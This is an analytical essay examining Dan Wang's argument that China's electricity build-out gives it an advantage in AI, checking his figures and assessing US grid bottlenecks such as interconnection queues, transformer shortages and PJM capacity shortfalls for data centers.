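# Dan Wang on China's Energy and Infrastructure Build-Out and the AI Competition

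## Why Wang thinks China builds quickly and the United States does not

Dan Wang, a research fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, writes about Chinese technology and manufacturing. He is best known for his bestseller *Breakneck: China's Quest to Engineer the Future* (August 2025), which argues that China has become very good at building physical things, while the United States has largely stopped building them. People who follow artificial intelligence have taken an interest because AI data centers need a great deal of electricity, and Wang thinks China's readiness to build power plants gives it an advantage in supplying it. He does not say that China is ahead in AI or bound to win. His view of AI comes from a broader theory about how the two countries govern themselves.

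Wang comes from Yunnan, in China's southwest. His family moved to Canada when he was seven and to the United States when he was in high school. After some time in Silicon Valley, he lived in China from 2017 to 2023, working as a technology analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Dan Wang on What China and America Can Learn from Each Other* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025) that his job there was to study the top 5 percent of the Chinese economy. He considers about half of the Chinese economy as a whole dysfunctional, though. The long annual letters he wrote from China won him a following in Silicon Valley. He then held a fellowship at Yale Law School's China center and moved to Stanford in 2025.

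### Engineers, lawyers and deep infrastructure

Wang calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society", basing the labels partly on leaders' training. He told the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University in October 2025 that at one point all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, were engineers. He argues that leaders with that background respond to most problems by building something. Guizhou, by his account China's fourth-poorest province, has fifteen airports and high-speed rail. He says these leaders also steer the economy like a machine, pushing talented people out of cryptocurrency and consumer apps and into semiconductors, aviation and clean technology.

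Wang thinks American leaders come disproportionately from law schools and think in terms of procedure. Procedure protects people against the state, but it also lets anyone who can afford a good lawyer stop a project, and Wang thinks the best-paid legal work mostly serves the rich. He says lawyers "block everything good and bad," which spares Americans a one-child policy but also leaves them with poor subways.

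Some of his evidence on credentials is imprecise. He told the Columbia interviewer that every Democratic presidential nominee from 1980 to 2024 had a law degree. But *The Engineering State*, a review of the book in American Affairs, notes that Jimmy Carter, the 1980 nominee, had an engineering background. Al Gore left law school without finishing.

The part of the theory that matters most for electricity concerns infrastructure and does not depend on anyone's academic training. In *The Real China Model*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs* that Wang wrote with the founder of Gavekal Dragonomics, Wang and Kroeber (2025) agree with the usual explanation of China's industrial rise that the state subsidized chosen industries and helped firms copy foreign technology. They put the subsidies and other support at one to two percent of GDP a year. They think this support worked because China had also built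 what they call deep infrastructure, the physical systems and human skills that many industries draw on at once. It includes an expressway network twice the length of the American interstate system, the mobile internet, an electricity grid that has grown faster than any other, and an industrial workforce of more than 70 million people. They say the grid grew without a master plan, as officials fixed power shortages in industrial zones and tried to free the railways from hauling coal.

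The workforce matters because of what Wang calls process knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down. He compares technology to cooking. Equipment is like the pots and stove, and written instructions are like the recipe, but someone who has both may still cook badly without know-how. A worker in Shenzhen might assemble iPhones one year and Huawei phones the next, then apply the same skills to drones or car batteries. When a country stops making things, it loses the people who know how, which makes the next industry harder to enter.

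Wang and Kroeber's favorite example is the electric car. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and rice cookers, announced in 2021 that it would build one, and within a few years it was selling cars in volume. Apple, with far more money, worked on a car for a decade and gave up in 2024. They conclude that Apple had no comparable infrastructure to draw on. But Apple makes most of its hardware in China, and Wang himself says that its hardware experience is mostly based there. With that much access to Chinese suppliers, Apple may have dropped its car for other reasons.

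### Five American cases

Wang's case against the lawyerly society rests heavily on examples of delay, and the obstacle differs from one to the next.

Wang says the story of Cape Wind radicalized him. A developer named Jim Gordon proposed building 130 turbines in Nantucket Sound, off Massachusetts. CommonWealth Beacon's *Cape Wind is all about the privilege and hypocrisy* estimates that they could have supplied three-fourths of the electricity that Cape Cod and the nearby islands needed. Wang says wealthy landowners hired top lawyers, including a Harvard professor, to protect their view of the sea. Other accounts largely support his. *The Cape Wind Offshore Wind Energy Project*, a law article sympathetic to the project, says permitting delayed it by nearly a decade, partly because of political pressure from a few homeowners with ocean views.

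The project was also in court while it sought permits. A state board approved its transmission cables in 2005, and that approval was still before a Massachusetts court in 2010. In a later federal case, *Town of Barnstable v. O'Connor*, a town, some local businesses and the Alliance to Protect Nantucket Sound sued state regulators and the company. Cape Wind then missed a December 31, 2014 deadline to secure financing and start construction. According to New England Diary, an opinion site hostile to the project's opponents, the company blamed the alliance's "unprecedented and relentless litigation". Two utilities moved to cancel their contracts to buy Cape Wind's power, and Gordon never built the wind farm.

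Some of this history fits Wang's theory less well. Part of the trouble was too little law. When Gordon chose his site, the federal government had no rules for wind turbines in federal waters, as Outside/In's *Windfall, Part 2* recounts, and he had to ask lawyers which agency could give him a permit (it was the Army Corps of Engineers). The law article also criticizes regulators for treating Cape Wind far more strictly than many offshore oil projects. So the same lawyerly society could approve offshore energy projects when it had a settled procedure for doing so.

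Permitting and regulation are the obstacle to building transmission lines. Wang and Kroeber say that Washington never removed the barriers to new lines, and that energy companies therefore struggled to use the solar and wind tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's 2022 climate law. Ferrey (2026), in a law review article, cites a 2022 projection by the Princeton engineer Jesse Jenkins that the country would forgo more than 80 percent of the law's potential emissions cuts if it could not build lines quickly. The projection supports Wang's view of how much is at stake, but it does not identify which rules cause the delay.

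Wang also criticizes how the rest of Biden's industrial policy was administered. In his *2025 letter*, he calls it "so plodding and proceduralist" that it built little before voters brought back Donald Trump. He and Kroeber cite a plan for universal internet service that had connected nobody by the time Biden left office and a national network of car chargers that still did not exist. Both programs came from the 2021 infrastructure law and relied on agencies to award grants. The Inflation Reduction Act, by contrast, worked largely through tax credits, which companies can claim without winning a grant. According to American Affairs, these credits drew at least some investment into manufacturing projects. "Slow spending" therefore seems a fair description of the grant programs but a doubtful one of the Inflation Reduction Act as a whole. Trump's budget law of July 2025 did further damage by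 beginning to phase out the solar and wind credits.

*Breakneck* compares two high-speed rail lines that began in 2008, when California voters approved one between San Francisco and Los Angeles and China started building one between Beijing and Shanghai. By the book's figures, China finished in three years for $36 billion, while California expects to open a first segment between 2030 and 2033. Chinese state media counted about 1.4 billion passenger trips in the Beijing–Shanghai line's first decade. Wang again blames administration, saying that California's rail authority advertises the union jobs it supports when it ought to be moving passengers. He doesn't separate the effect of lawsuits from that of land purchases or money, so the comparison is better evidence of the delay than of its cause. When Cowen asked him where America should have better high-speed rail, Wang named the corridor from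 Boston to Washington and the big cities of Texas, and said "probably not" to San Francisco and Los Angeles.

In September 2025 immigration agents raided a battery plant under construction in Georgia and detained South Korean engineers. Wang writes that the government put 300 of them in chains before deporting them, and he expects other foreign engineers to hesitate to accept American postings. The raid matters to his theory because the engineers had process knowledge that the United States lacks. By contrast, he says, China for decades welcomed managers from Apple and Tesla who trained its workers. But the obstacle in Georgia was immigration politics rather than a lawsuit or permit. An executive agency acted quickly and, in Wang's view, destructively, which is closer to the vice he attributes to governments run by engineers.

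### What Wang does not recommend

Wang says the United States should not become like China in order to build. He points instead to Spain, France, Denmark and Japan, which have good infrastructure, respect people's rights and build at a fraction of New York's costs. His estimates of that fraction vary. He told the Columbia interviewer that these countries build at about a tenth of the cost of the Second Avenue subway, and told Cowen that the subway cost eight times as much per mile as lines in Madrid and Paris. He would like America to be 20 percent more engineering-minded and China to be 50 percent more lawyerly.

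Wang wants China to change because he thinks its worst policies came from the same habit that built the bridges. With both the one-child policy and zero-Covid, the attempt to eliminate the virus through lockdowns and mass testing, the government made a number the goal and treated society as a means of reaching it. *Breakneck* describes a party secretary in Shandong province who decided that there would be no births for a hundred days. Wang, who lived through zero-Covid, thinks courts or some other check on the state might have softened both campaigns.

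He and Kroeber propose a fairly conventional program for Washington. They want a larger electricity system that uses nuclear power, gas and renewables, with more batteries and high-voltage lines. They also want faster permitting, more public money for research and an end to Trump's tariffs. They favor a liberal immigration policy because much of the process knowledge America needs is now in other countries.

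### Objections to the framework

In their conversation, Cowen raised the simplest objection to Wang's explanation, which is that income may account for the difference. The United States of the 1950s was poorer, had lower wages and a smaller service sector, and did extraordinarily well at manufacturing; China may just be at that stage now. Wang conceded much of this, agreeing that China resembles 1950s America, including in its highway building, and in some ways the America of 1900. He expects China to keep building anyway, because Chinese firms chase market share more than profit, because state-owned companies and civil engineers always have a next project planned, and because the Communist Party cares about technology more than perhaps any other large institution. This argument is about incentives, and engineering degrees play a small part in it. China's behavior as it grows richer will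 test his prediction.

Cowen then turned to China's neighbors. He said Taiwan has had three lawyers and no engineers as president, crediting GPT-5 for the count. South Korea's leaders included economists, bureaucrats, a few lawyers and one engineer, and Lee Kuan Yew, who built modern Singapore, was a lawyer. All three places have excellent infrastructure and are richer than China. Wang answered that China has done so much more than Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. When Cowen pointed out that those countries have higher manufacturing output per person, Wang turned to social control, saying that others in the region had birth planning and pandemic rules but none pushed them as hard as China did. This is a decent defense of the engineering state as an explanation of zero-Covid, but it doesn't answer Cowen's objection to using it to explain subways and power plants.

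China also kept building when fewer of its leaders were engineers. Wu (2025), in *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'*, cites a count by the writer Jonathon Sine in which engineers made up 70 percent of the Politburo in 2002, 20 percent in 2017 and 33 percent in 2022. American Affairs objects that lawyers ran the United States throughout its own industrialization, and Stephen Grenville of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that lawyerly America built the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams and the interstate highways. Wang himself counts 13 lawyers among the first 16 presidents. His answer, so far as he has one, is that the lawyerly society in his sense is recent. He traces it to the reaction against highway builders and polluters led by Jane Jacobs, Rachel Carson and Ralph Nader, which he considers justified at the time. On that reading, the theory needs to explain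 a change in what American law lets people block, and the number of lawyers in office explains little.

Wu explains Chinese speed more concretely. Local officials win promotion for growth, can assemble land quickly and borrow from state-backed lenders, and face few lawsuits from the people they displace. In America, authority is spread across many jurisdictions, and landowners and environmental groups can easily sue. Wang told Cowen something similar about officials' incentives, so he and Wu roughly agree on the mechanism. They disagree about how fully an account of Chinese speed should cover its drawbacks.

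*The Dark Side of China's Success*, a published reply to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, argues that China's process knowledge came with enormous social harm, borne by migrant workers with unequal citizenship, and that the United States cannot copy the results without the coercive party-state that produced them. The historical point is strong, and Wang and Kroeber, who dwell on waste and corruption in their essay, say little about those workers. The claim that the results and the coercion are inseparable is harder to accept. Transmission lines, research grants and visas for engineers do not require a party-state, and the European countries that Wang admires build cheaply without one. In his letter, Wang rejects a similar charge from the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Angela Zhang, who in his view wrote as if he were advocating lawless state capitalism.

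The reply is stronger on permitting. Some of the procedures that delay a power line also let people hold the state to account, and calling for faster permits does not settle which procedures to give up. Wu complains that *Breakneck* offers little guidance on that choice. Wang more or less agrees, and credits another reviewer, Charles Yang, with noticing that the book is short on policy and that its real aim is to change the culture of the people who govern.

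## Wang's case that electricity gives China an advantage in AI

Wang argues that if AI keeps growing, American data centers will run short of power before Chinese ones do, and China could then gain ground. Training and running advanced AI takes very large amounts of electricity, and China has expanded its supply for twenty-five years while American supply has grown little. Wang made this case in pieces between August 2025 and early 2026, and its emphasis changed over that period.

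### What he said and when

AI was a minor theme of *The Real China Model*, which Wang and Kroeber published in August 2025. They argued that Chinese AI firms lacked the best American chips but had excellent engineers, older chips, plenty of data and "a near-unlimited supply of cheap electricity." They put Chinese language models at most six months behind the American leaders. Electricity was one of several reasons they gave for thinking American export controls had not worked.

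That October, Wang published an article in the *Financial Times* on how China could win in AI. He summarized it a day later for the Center on Global Energy Policy. He granted that the United States was "still definitely in the lead," with better chips, better reasoning models and a lot of talent, but he based his case for China partly on electricity. He said China had twice the electrical capacity of the United States, and that the gap might widen because China was building much more solar and nuclear.

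On October 31, Wang told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that America's data-center boom was extremely impressive. But he said a central planner would ask what data centers need and find that the country had not invested enough in electricity. The planner would also ask about water and angry neighbors in places like Virginia.

Wang made this case most fully in his annual letter of January 2026, where he wrote that "superintelligence will demand a superload of power." He thought the United States had built data centers superbly but neglected other bottlenecks. He wanted it to build more power, revive its manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI. Otherwise, he warned, "China might do better when compute is no longer the main bottleneck."

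Compute usually means the computing power available to train and run AI models, which depends on chips, data centers and electricity. Wang seems to use the word more narrowly. He told the Columbia interviewer that America's compute advantage came from advanced chips, so he is probably imagining a time when chips are no longer scarce. He doesn't say when that will be, and until then China's extra electricity is less useful to its AI companies.

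His later statements are mostly about other uses of electricity. A *New York Times* op-ed from the same month, reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next as *Trump is obsessed with oil*, is about cars, batteries and drones and doesn't mention AI. On the Manifold podcast in late January, he again talked about China "winning the electrical age" but made no argument about powering data centers. His advice to build more power therefore depends less on any forecast about AI, since a country can use the electricity for factories and vehicles if AI disappoints.

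Some American technology companies argue more forcefully than Wang does that electricity gives China an advantage in AI. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report OpenAI's warning that an "electron gap" with China threatens American leadership. They also cite Elon Musk, who expects China's lead in electricity to help it gain far more computing power than anyone else. Both OpenAI and Musk's xAI want power quickly for their own data centers, so their agreement with Wang is not very strong independent evidence.

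### How China came to have so much electricity

The build-out began long before AI was a reason for it. Wang and Kroeber say officials were trying to fix power shortages and railways crowded with coal. A power station near a coal mine, with a long transmission line to the coast, helps with both.

Wang and Kroeber say that China has added the equivalent of Britain's electricity supply every year for a quarter of a century, which is about right. If China produced a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000, as Wang says, it produced roughly 1.3 trillion kilowatt-hours. Yew and Wen put the 2025 figure at 10.6 trillion, so the average increase is about 370 billion a year, somewhat more than Britain generates.

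Strategic reasons for the build-out came later. Wang told the Columbia interviewer that Chinese leaders worry about oil arriving through the Straits of Hormuz and Malacca, and that electric cars let them substitute domestic coal, nuclear, wind and solar power. By his figures, 54 percent of the new cars sold in China in 2025 were electric or plug-in hybrids. Electricity now supplies nearly 30 percent of the energy China uses, compared with 22 percent in the United States. He and Kroeber write that by 2025 the government was also well aware that cheap power would help it in AI. In his letter Wang goes further, saying Beijing is building so much "to make sure that no data center shall be in want." Given the history he and Kroeber tell, that overstates AI's role, since any advantage China has in AI is largely a by-product of building power for other reasons.

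Power plants are of limited use to a distant data center. Much of China's best sun and wind is in the north and west, while most of its people and industry are in the east. Ultra-high-voltage lines, which run at about 800,000 volts or more, connect the two with low losses. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, which cuts the heat lost in the wire to a quarter, because that loss rises with the square of the current. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) describes these lines as carrying clean power thousands of miles, from deserts to data hubs.

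Batteries can save the midday surplus from solar panels for the evening, though they generate nothing and lose a little of what they store. The same columnist says that China's battery storage tripled between 2021 and 2024, which looks low for an industry that had barely started in 2021. How long a battery can run matters as much as how much power it can deliver. One that delivers 1 gigawatt (GW) and holds 2 gigawatt-hours could run a 1 GW data center for two hours, which covers part of an evening but not a cloudy week. China still relies heavily on coal for steady supply, as Wang acknowledges. He told the Columbia interviewer that coal provided about 60 percent of the country's total energy.

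### Checking his numbers

Wang usually argues this with a few striking comparisons, which he repeated on a Hoover Institution podcast in early 2026. His figures vary from one occasion to the next.

| Date | Source | Solar added in a year, China and US | Reactors under construction, China and US | China's total supply relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Center on Global Energy Policy | 500 GW and 50 GW | – | twice the capacity |
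| October 2025 | Conversations with Tyler | 300 GW and 30 GW | 33 and 0 | – |
| January 2026 | Wang's letter | – | – | over 2.5 times the capacity in 2024 |
| January 2026 | DT Next | – | close to 40 and 0 | nearly 2.5 times the electricity produced in 2024 |
| Early 2026 | Hoover Institution | about 300 GW and 30 GW | about 40 and 0 | – |

The higher solar figure, 500 GW, is almost certainly wrong. Wang was speaking from memory when he credited it to the energy think tank Ember. China added 543 GW of capacity of every kind in 2025, according to *Power Divide*, by the newsletter fincom. If 500 GW of that were solar, only 43 GW would remain for all the wind, coal, nuclear, gas and hydropower China built that year. Part of the confusion may come from the two ways of measuring a solar farm, by the rating of its panels or by the smaller amount of power it can send to the grid. But the two measures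 typically differ by 20 or 30 percent, too little to turn 300 into 500. Wang used 300 on the two later occasions, and it is the better number. The ratio is ten to one either way, so the error barely affects his argument.

He gave no source for his reactor counts. The rise from 33 to about 40 within three months could reflect new construction, rounding, or a count that includes reactors China has approved but not yet started.

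Wang's comparisons of total supply mix up capacity, the most power that a country's plants can deliver at one moment, and generation, the electricity they produce over a year. In the letter he says that China's capacity went from a third of America's in 2000 to more than two and a half times America's in 2024. In the op-ed he says almost the same thing about the electricity China produced. According to fincom, China had about 3,900 GW of capacity after its 2025 additions and the United States about 1,500 GW, a ratio of 2.6. Without the 543 GW that China added in 2025, the ratio at the end of 2024 was about 2.2, closer to the "twice" of his October interview than to the letter. For generation, Yew and Wen give a ratio of 2.4 in 2025. Wang was therefore a little high on both measures for 2024, but roughly right about the size of the gap.

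The chart he describes in the letter, with a nearly flat American line, also fits generation better than capacity. The United States had around 800 GW of capacity in 2000, according to government statistics, and has since added many gas plants, wind farms and solar farms. Generation hardly rose because customers used little more electricity. This weakens the chart as evidence for Wang's theory of the lawyerly society, since a country with flat demand has little reason to build. But flat demand doesn't show that the country could build quickly if demand jumped.

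Comparing capacity can also mislead when the plants are of different kinds. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of what it would produce running at full power all year. Nuclear plants often reach 90 percent. Solar panels produce nothing at night and little under heavy cloud, so their capacity factor is much lower, roughly 14 percent in China. At that rate, 300 GW of new panels produce an average of 42 GW, or about 368 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Thirty-three reactors of 1.1 GW each have a combined capacity of only 36 GW, but at 90 percent they average nearly 33 GW, or about 286 TWh a year.

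The panels have eight times the capacity of the reactors but produce only about 30 percent more electricity. They would match the reactors' output even at a capacity factor of 11 percent. But China installs that much solar in a single year, while the reactors will come into service over several. One year's solar additions generate about 3.5 percent as much electricity as China produced in total in 2025.

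The reactors have an advantage over solar panels because they run at night. *Energy will decide the AI race*, an opinion piece in The Guardian Nigeria, puts the needs of the data centers that OpenAI and its partners are planning at 10 GW, about as much as New York City uses at its summer peak. Running constantly, those data centers would use 88 TWh a year. Generating that much from solar at Chinese capacity factors would take about 71 GW of panels, plus enough batteries or other plants to cover the nights. Wang's list of gigawatts leaves out this difference, so it somewhat favors China.

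China's lead will probably keep growing, though it is hard to say how fast. Yew and Wen report that under its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, China aims to add 1,500 GW, two-thirds of it renewable. That is 300 GW a year, well below the 2025 pace. Fincom cites a projection of 3,400 GW over five years, which would require China to build faster than it ever has. Wang writes in his letter that Beijing's numerical targets for AI should be taken seriously but not literally, and it seems sensible to treat these figures the same way.

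### Why he doesn't think there is a finish line

Wang's interest in electricity is tied to his view of how long the competition will last. Many people in Silicon Valley, he writes, expect it to end soon, with one side gaining a "decisive strategic advantage." The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and means a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. An AI might provide this lead by disabling an enemy's military communications, or by improving itself so fast that nobody could catch up. Wang thinks this belief helps explain the chip controls that the Biden administration announced in 2022, because pushing China to develop its own chips hardly matters if the contest will be over in a few years.

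He doubts it for two main reasons. First, he says China is behind in AI, but not by years, so if an American lab built a superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow closely. He compares this with the atomic bomb, which the United States could not keep to itself. (The Soviet Union tested one four years after the Americans did.) Second, he distrusts the style of reasoning, because people who believe that AI will bring either utopia or catastrophe within a couple of years lose interest in any problem that will take five or ten years to solve.

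A country can't change its electricity grid much in two years, so a short contest would depend mostly on the chips and models that each side already has, and the United States leads in both. Over ten or twenty years, the period Wang told the Hoover Institution he mostly thinks about, a country can transform its grid, as China has done once already. He therefore prefers to talk about winning "the AI future," by which he means building good models and also getting a whole society to use them. Widespread use also takes electricity, because models consume it every time someone runs them.

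This part of his case is weaker than the arithmetic. He concedes that his reasoning fails if the advantage is "decisive immediately," and some of the people he disagrees with expect that it will be. A lead of a few months could be enough if an AI system can greatly improve itself within weeks. The comparison with the bomb doesn't settle the matter, because a bomb can't improve itself. Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, told Wang on the show that he expected AI to begin improving itself, perhaps in five or ten years. Wang answered that "all bets are off" in that scenario and admitted that he found it hard to address the argument. He has therefore set the scenario aside without refuting it. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, which responds to his letter, suggests that the answer depends on whether one thinks the two countries are in an existential struggle.

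### His other reasons, and what he would do

Electricity is only one of the advantages Wang sees for China. Many leading AI researchers earned their degrees at Chinese universities, and he thinks immigration policy, safer cities or homesickness could draw some of them back. But on Manifold he cited, from memory, a count in which 90 percent of the leading researchers had so far stayed in the United States. He also expects China to get more physical output from AI because it has more factories. He jokes that Americans may use AI to write more slide decks and lawsuits, while the Chinese use it to make more electronics, drones and munitions.

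Wang and Kroeber's advice for Washington begins with a larger power system that mixes nuclear, gas and renewables. They want more storage and high-voltage lines to get more out of the renewables, and permitting reform because regulation adds to the cost of anything new. They also think large projects would create demand for new technologies and train the people who build them, much as the railroads once did. They say Washington must tolerate some waste but should not copy Beijing's "massive and often wasteful investments." In the op-ed, Wang complains that the Trump administration is delaying and canceling solar and wind projects while favoring coal and gas.

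Wang doesn't say how much of each power source the United States needs or which should come first. Over the twenty years he considers, this may not matter much, since the country could build all of them. It matters more to a company that can finish a data center in a couple of years, because a reactor ordered today won't be ready by then.

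## Can the United States power its data centers in time?

When Wang and Cowen talked on Conversations with Tyler in October 2025, Cowen used data centers to argue that America can still build. He said American companies were about to spend trillions of dollars on them without knowing whether they would make money, and that the country was "way ahead of China." If power ran short at home, he said, the companies could build in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which have plenty of energy and no residents' groups that can stop a project. He counted such allies as part of American infrastructure.

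Wang conceded that American companies can build quickly, but he worried about power, water and angry neighbors. He added that Silicon Valley was handling public opinion badly, and he wondered how well American alliances would survive Trump. A year later, Cowen looks right about the speed of building, and Wang's warning about neighbors has held up better than his warning about power.

### Where the time goes

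Companies can build a data center in under two years, according to Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*, but a grid connection in northern Virginia can take up to seven years. The developer needs a site with local approval, then permits for construction and for air pollution from any generators. Next, the grid operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the data center connected to see which lines and substations it would overload.

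*Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) describes the next steps. The developer receives an estimate for the upgrades and decides whether to go on. If it does, a second study works out the physical connection, and the two sides sign an agreement. The utility starts the upgrades only after that, and they may include new lines and transformers, the machines that step voltage up or down. A power plant also has to supply the extra electricity, and new plants wait in a separate queue. In 2024 the median large plant waited 30 months for approval to connect and another 35 to begin operating, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

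Permits and lawsuits seem to explain less of this than Wang's theory would suggest, at least in friendly states, where permits take little time. Texas took no more than two weeks to approve gas turbines for Stargate, the data center that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene. In Indiana, construction of an Amazon data center for Anthropic went ahead during air-quality permitting, and nearly 500 megawatts (MW) was running within eighteen months. Permitting is a bigger obstacle for long transmission lines. The United States built about 700 miles of new lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year in the previous five years.

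The rules of the queue cause a separate delay. In the early 2000s, regulators told grid operators to handle requests in the order they arrived, so that utilities could not favor their own plants. Joining the queue was nearly free, so developers filed speculative requests or asked to connect the same project in several places. They withdrew 72 percent of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies of projects further back. One restudy raised a wind farm's bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running.

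The totals in these queues are therefore poor evidence of real demand. Allianz puts requests nationwide at 1.84 terawatts, more than all American power plants can deliver at once. But industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of their data center requests when they have to pay.

Texas lets new power plants connect before the utility has finished grid upgrades if they agree to cut their output when lines are overloaded. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country. Texas uses the same transformers as other states, so much of that gap probably comes from the rules. Holding on to fair procedures after they have stopped being useful is close to what Wang means by a lawyerly society, even when the delays don't involve lawsuits.

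Wang's theory of lawyers doesn't explain the equipment shortage, because faster permits would not help with it. Large transformers now take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five, compared with one before the pandemic. Most of them are imported, and a shortage of skilled workers is one cause of the delay. But both facts fit his other complaint, that America has lost much of its process knowledge.

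The United States has added little new power generation largely because demand was flat for many years. Fortune (2025) also attributes this to private investors wanting their money back sooner than a large power project can return it.

### How short is PJM?

PJM runs the largest American grid, covering all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Chicago, including northern Virginia. It holds auctions in which power plants commit in advance to being available when demand is high. The auction for the year beginning in June 2028 fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's target. PJM (2026) blames the shortfall on large users of electricity, whose demand is growing faster than supply.

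PJM now plans a one-time purchase of extra capacity, with contracts of up to 15 years. It would open bidding in March 2027 and announce the results in May, about a year before it needs the power. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, so any winning bidder that needs one and has not already ordered it will probably be late.

Reliability in PJM could start to fail by 2030, according to a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator described in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026). In the study's worst case, PJM would be unable to meet all demand on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times as often as its planning standard allows.

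These numbers depend on how many data centers get built. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites an estimate by analysts at the investment bank Jefferies that PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW, less than a tenth of the original target, because utilities have lowered their forecasts of demand from large new users. PJM has a real problem, but much of the shortfall may have come from data centers that utilities no longer expect by 2028.

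### Ways around the grid

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing power, thinks American power will "probably" keep up with data centers (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford an expensive way of powering them.

Developers have kept building larger data centers so far. The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Stargate, which now has seven American sites, had 0.3 GW running by April 2026 and is on course to pass 9 GW by 2029, though that would require a thirtyfold increase in about three years. If current trends continue, American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030, not much less than the average of 120 GW that all American industry used in 2025.

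Most companies that don't want to wait burn gas on site. When Elon Musk's xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. On-site power can save a year or more, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without it American data centers would take about as long as German ones. They cite an estimate that 30 percent of planned American data centers expect to use on-site power.

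Buyers of gas turbines also face a wait, however. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out through 2028. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, and it becomes hard to manage for data centers that need several gigawatts. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports, based on satellite tracking, that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage. AI data centers' demand also swings quickly and widely, which strains the generators. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in neighborhoods near the turbines.

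Data centers could also use less power when the grid is most strained. If they cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, all of it at those times, the existing system could support another 76 GW of demand. That cut is equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. Batteries would help, since the worst peaks often last only a few hours. Some computing can also wait or move elsewhere. Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* blames the lack of a framework that rewards large users for cutting back when power is scarce. PJM has instead proposed a plan that would let it cut large users' power during shortages, according to Aton (2026), *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*.

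Nuclear power will take longer. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania once its owner restarts it, but that reactor would supply only about 0.8 GW, and few others are fit to restart. Data center companies also have conditional agreements to buy 45 GW from small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but most of those plants don't exist yet.

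Cowen's Gulf option has become riskier since he proposed it. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. The Gulf countries also generate too little electricity to host most of the American build-out, though they could host some of it. Together they generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, while running 100 GW of data centers all year would take 876 TWh.

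### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the cost of delays by modeling the same 100 MW data center, filled with Nvidia chips, in ten countries. The model adds up twelve years of revenue and costs plus the value of the business at the end, discounting future money at about 6 percent a year. It averages two cases: in one, the owner waits for a grid connection, and in the other, it burns gas until the connection arrives. In the model, the American data center is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. They also used the model to estimate how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

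| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

A delay is so expensive mainly because the data center could earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. The 5.5 percent loss is close to the effect of discounting alone, since delaying any income by a year at a 6 percent discount rate reduces its value by 5.7 percent. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of an investor's loss. It probably understates the loss to an AI company that falls behind its competitors, and it doesn't measure the loss to a country.

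Wang is right that a shortage of power can hold back AI. But he and Kroeber stressed that China's electricity is cheap, and the model suggests that price matters less than how soon the power is available.

The United States also does better in the model than Wang's theory would suggest. An American data center takes about 24 months to start running, compared with 22 in the UAE and 42 in Germany, and the United States ranks second of the ten countries for returns. Another year's delay would drop it to fifth. In a scenario with a long Gulf war, the UAE falls from first place to sixth.

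Two omissions limit the conclusions the model can support. Its ten countries do not include China. Its timelines also leave out early planning and land permits, because companies rarely publish those dates, so the model misses some of the delay Wang's theory is about.

### Washington, the states and the neighbors

The federal government has tried to get data centers built and connected to the grid faster. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews of large data centers and to offer federal land for them. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gave six grid operators 60 days to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose new ones. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, the commission's review covers faster connections, flexible service and who pays for new lines. But states, counties and utilities make many of the important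 decisions, and federal orders don't supply the transformers that data centers need.

The administration has also made wind power harder to build. On his first day back in office, Trump suspended new federal approvals for wind farms. A judge struck down the suspension in December 2025. Later that month the Interior Department halted five offshore wind farms already under construction, including a large one off Virginia. Judges let the work resume, protecting construction from the executive, which is roughly the reverse of what happened with Cape Wind.

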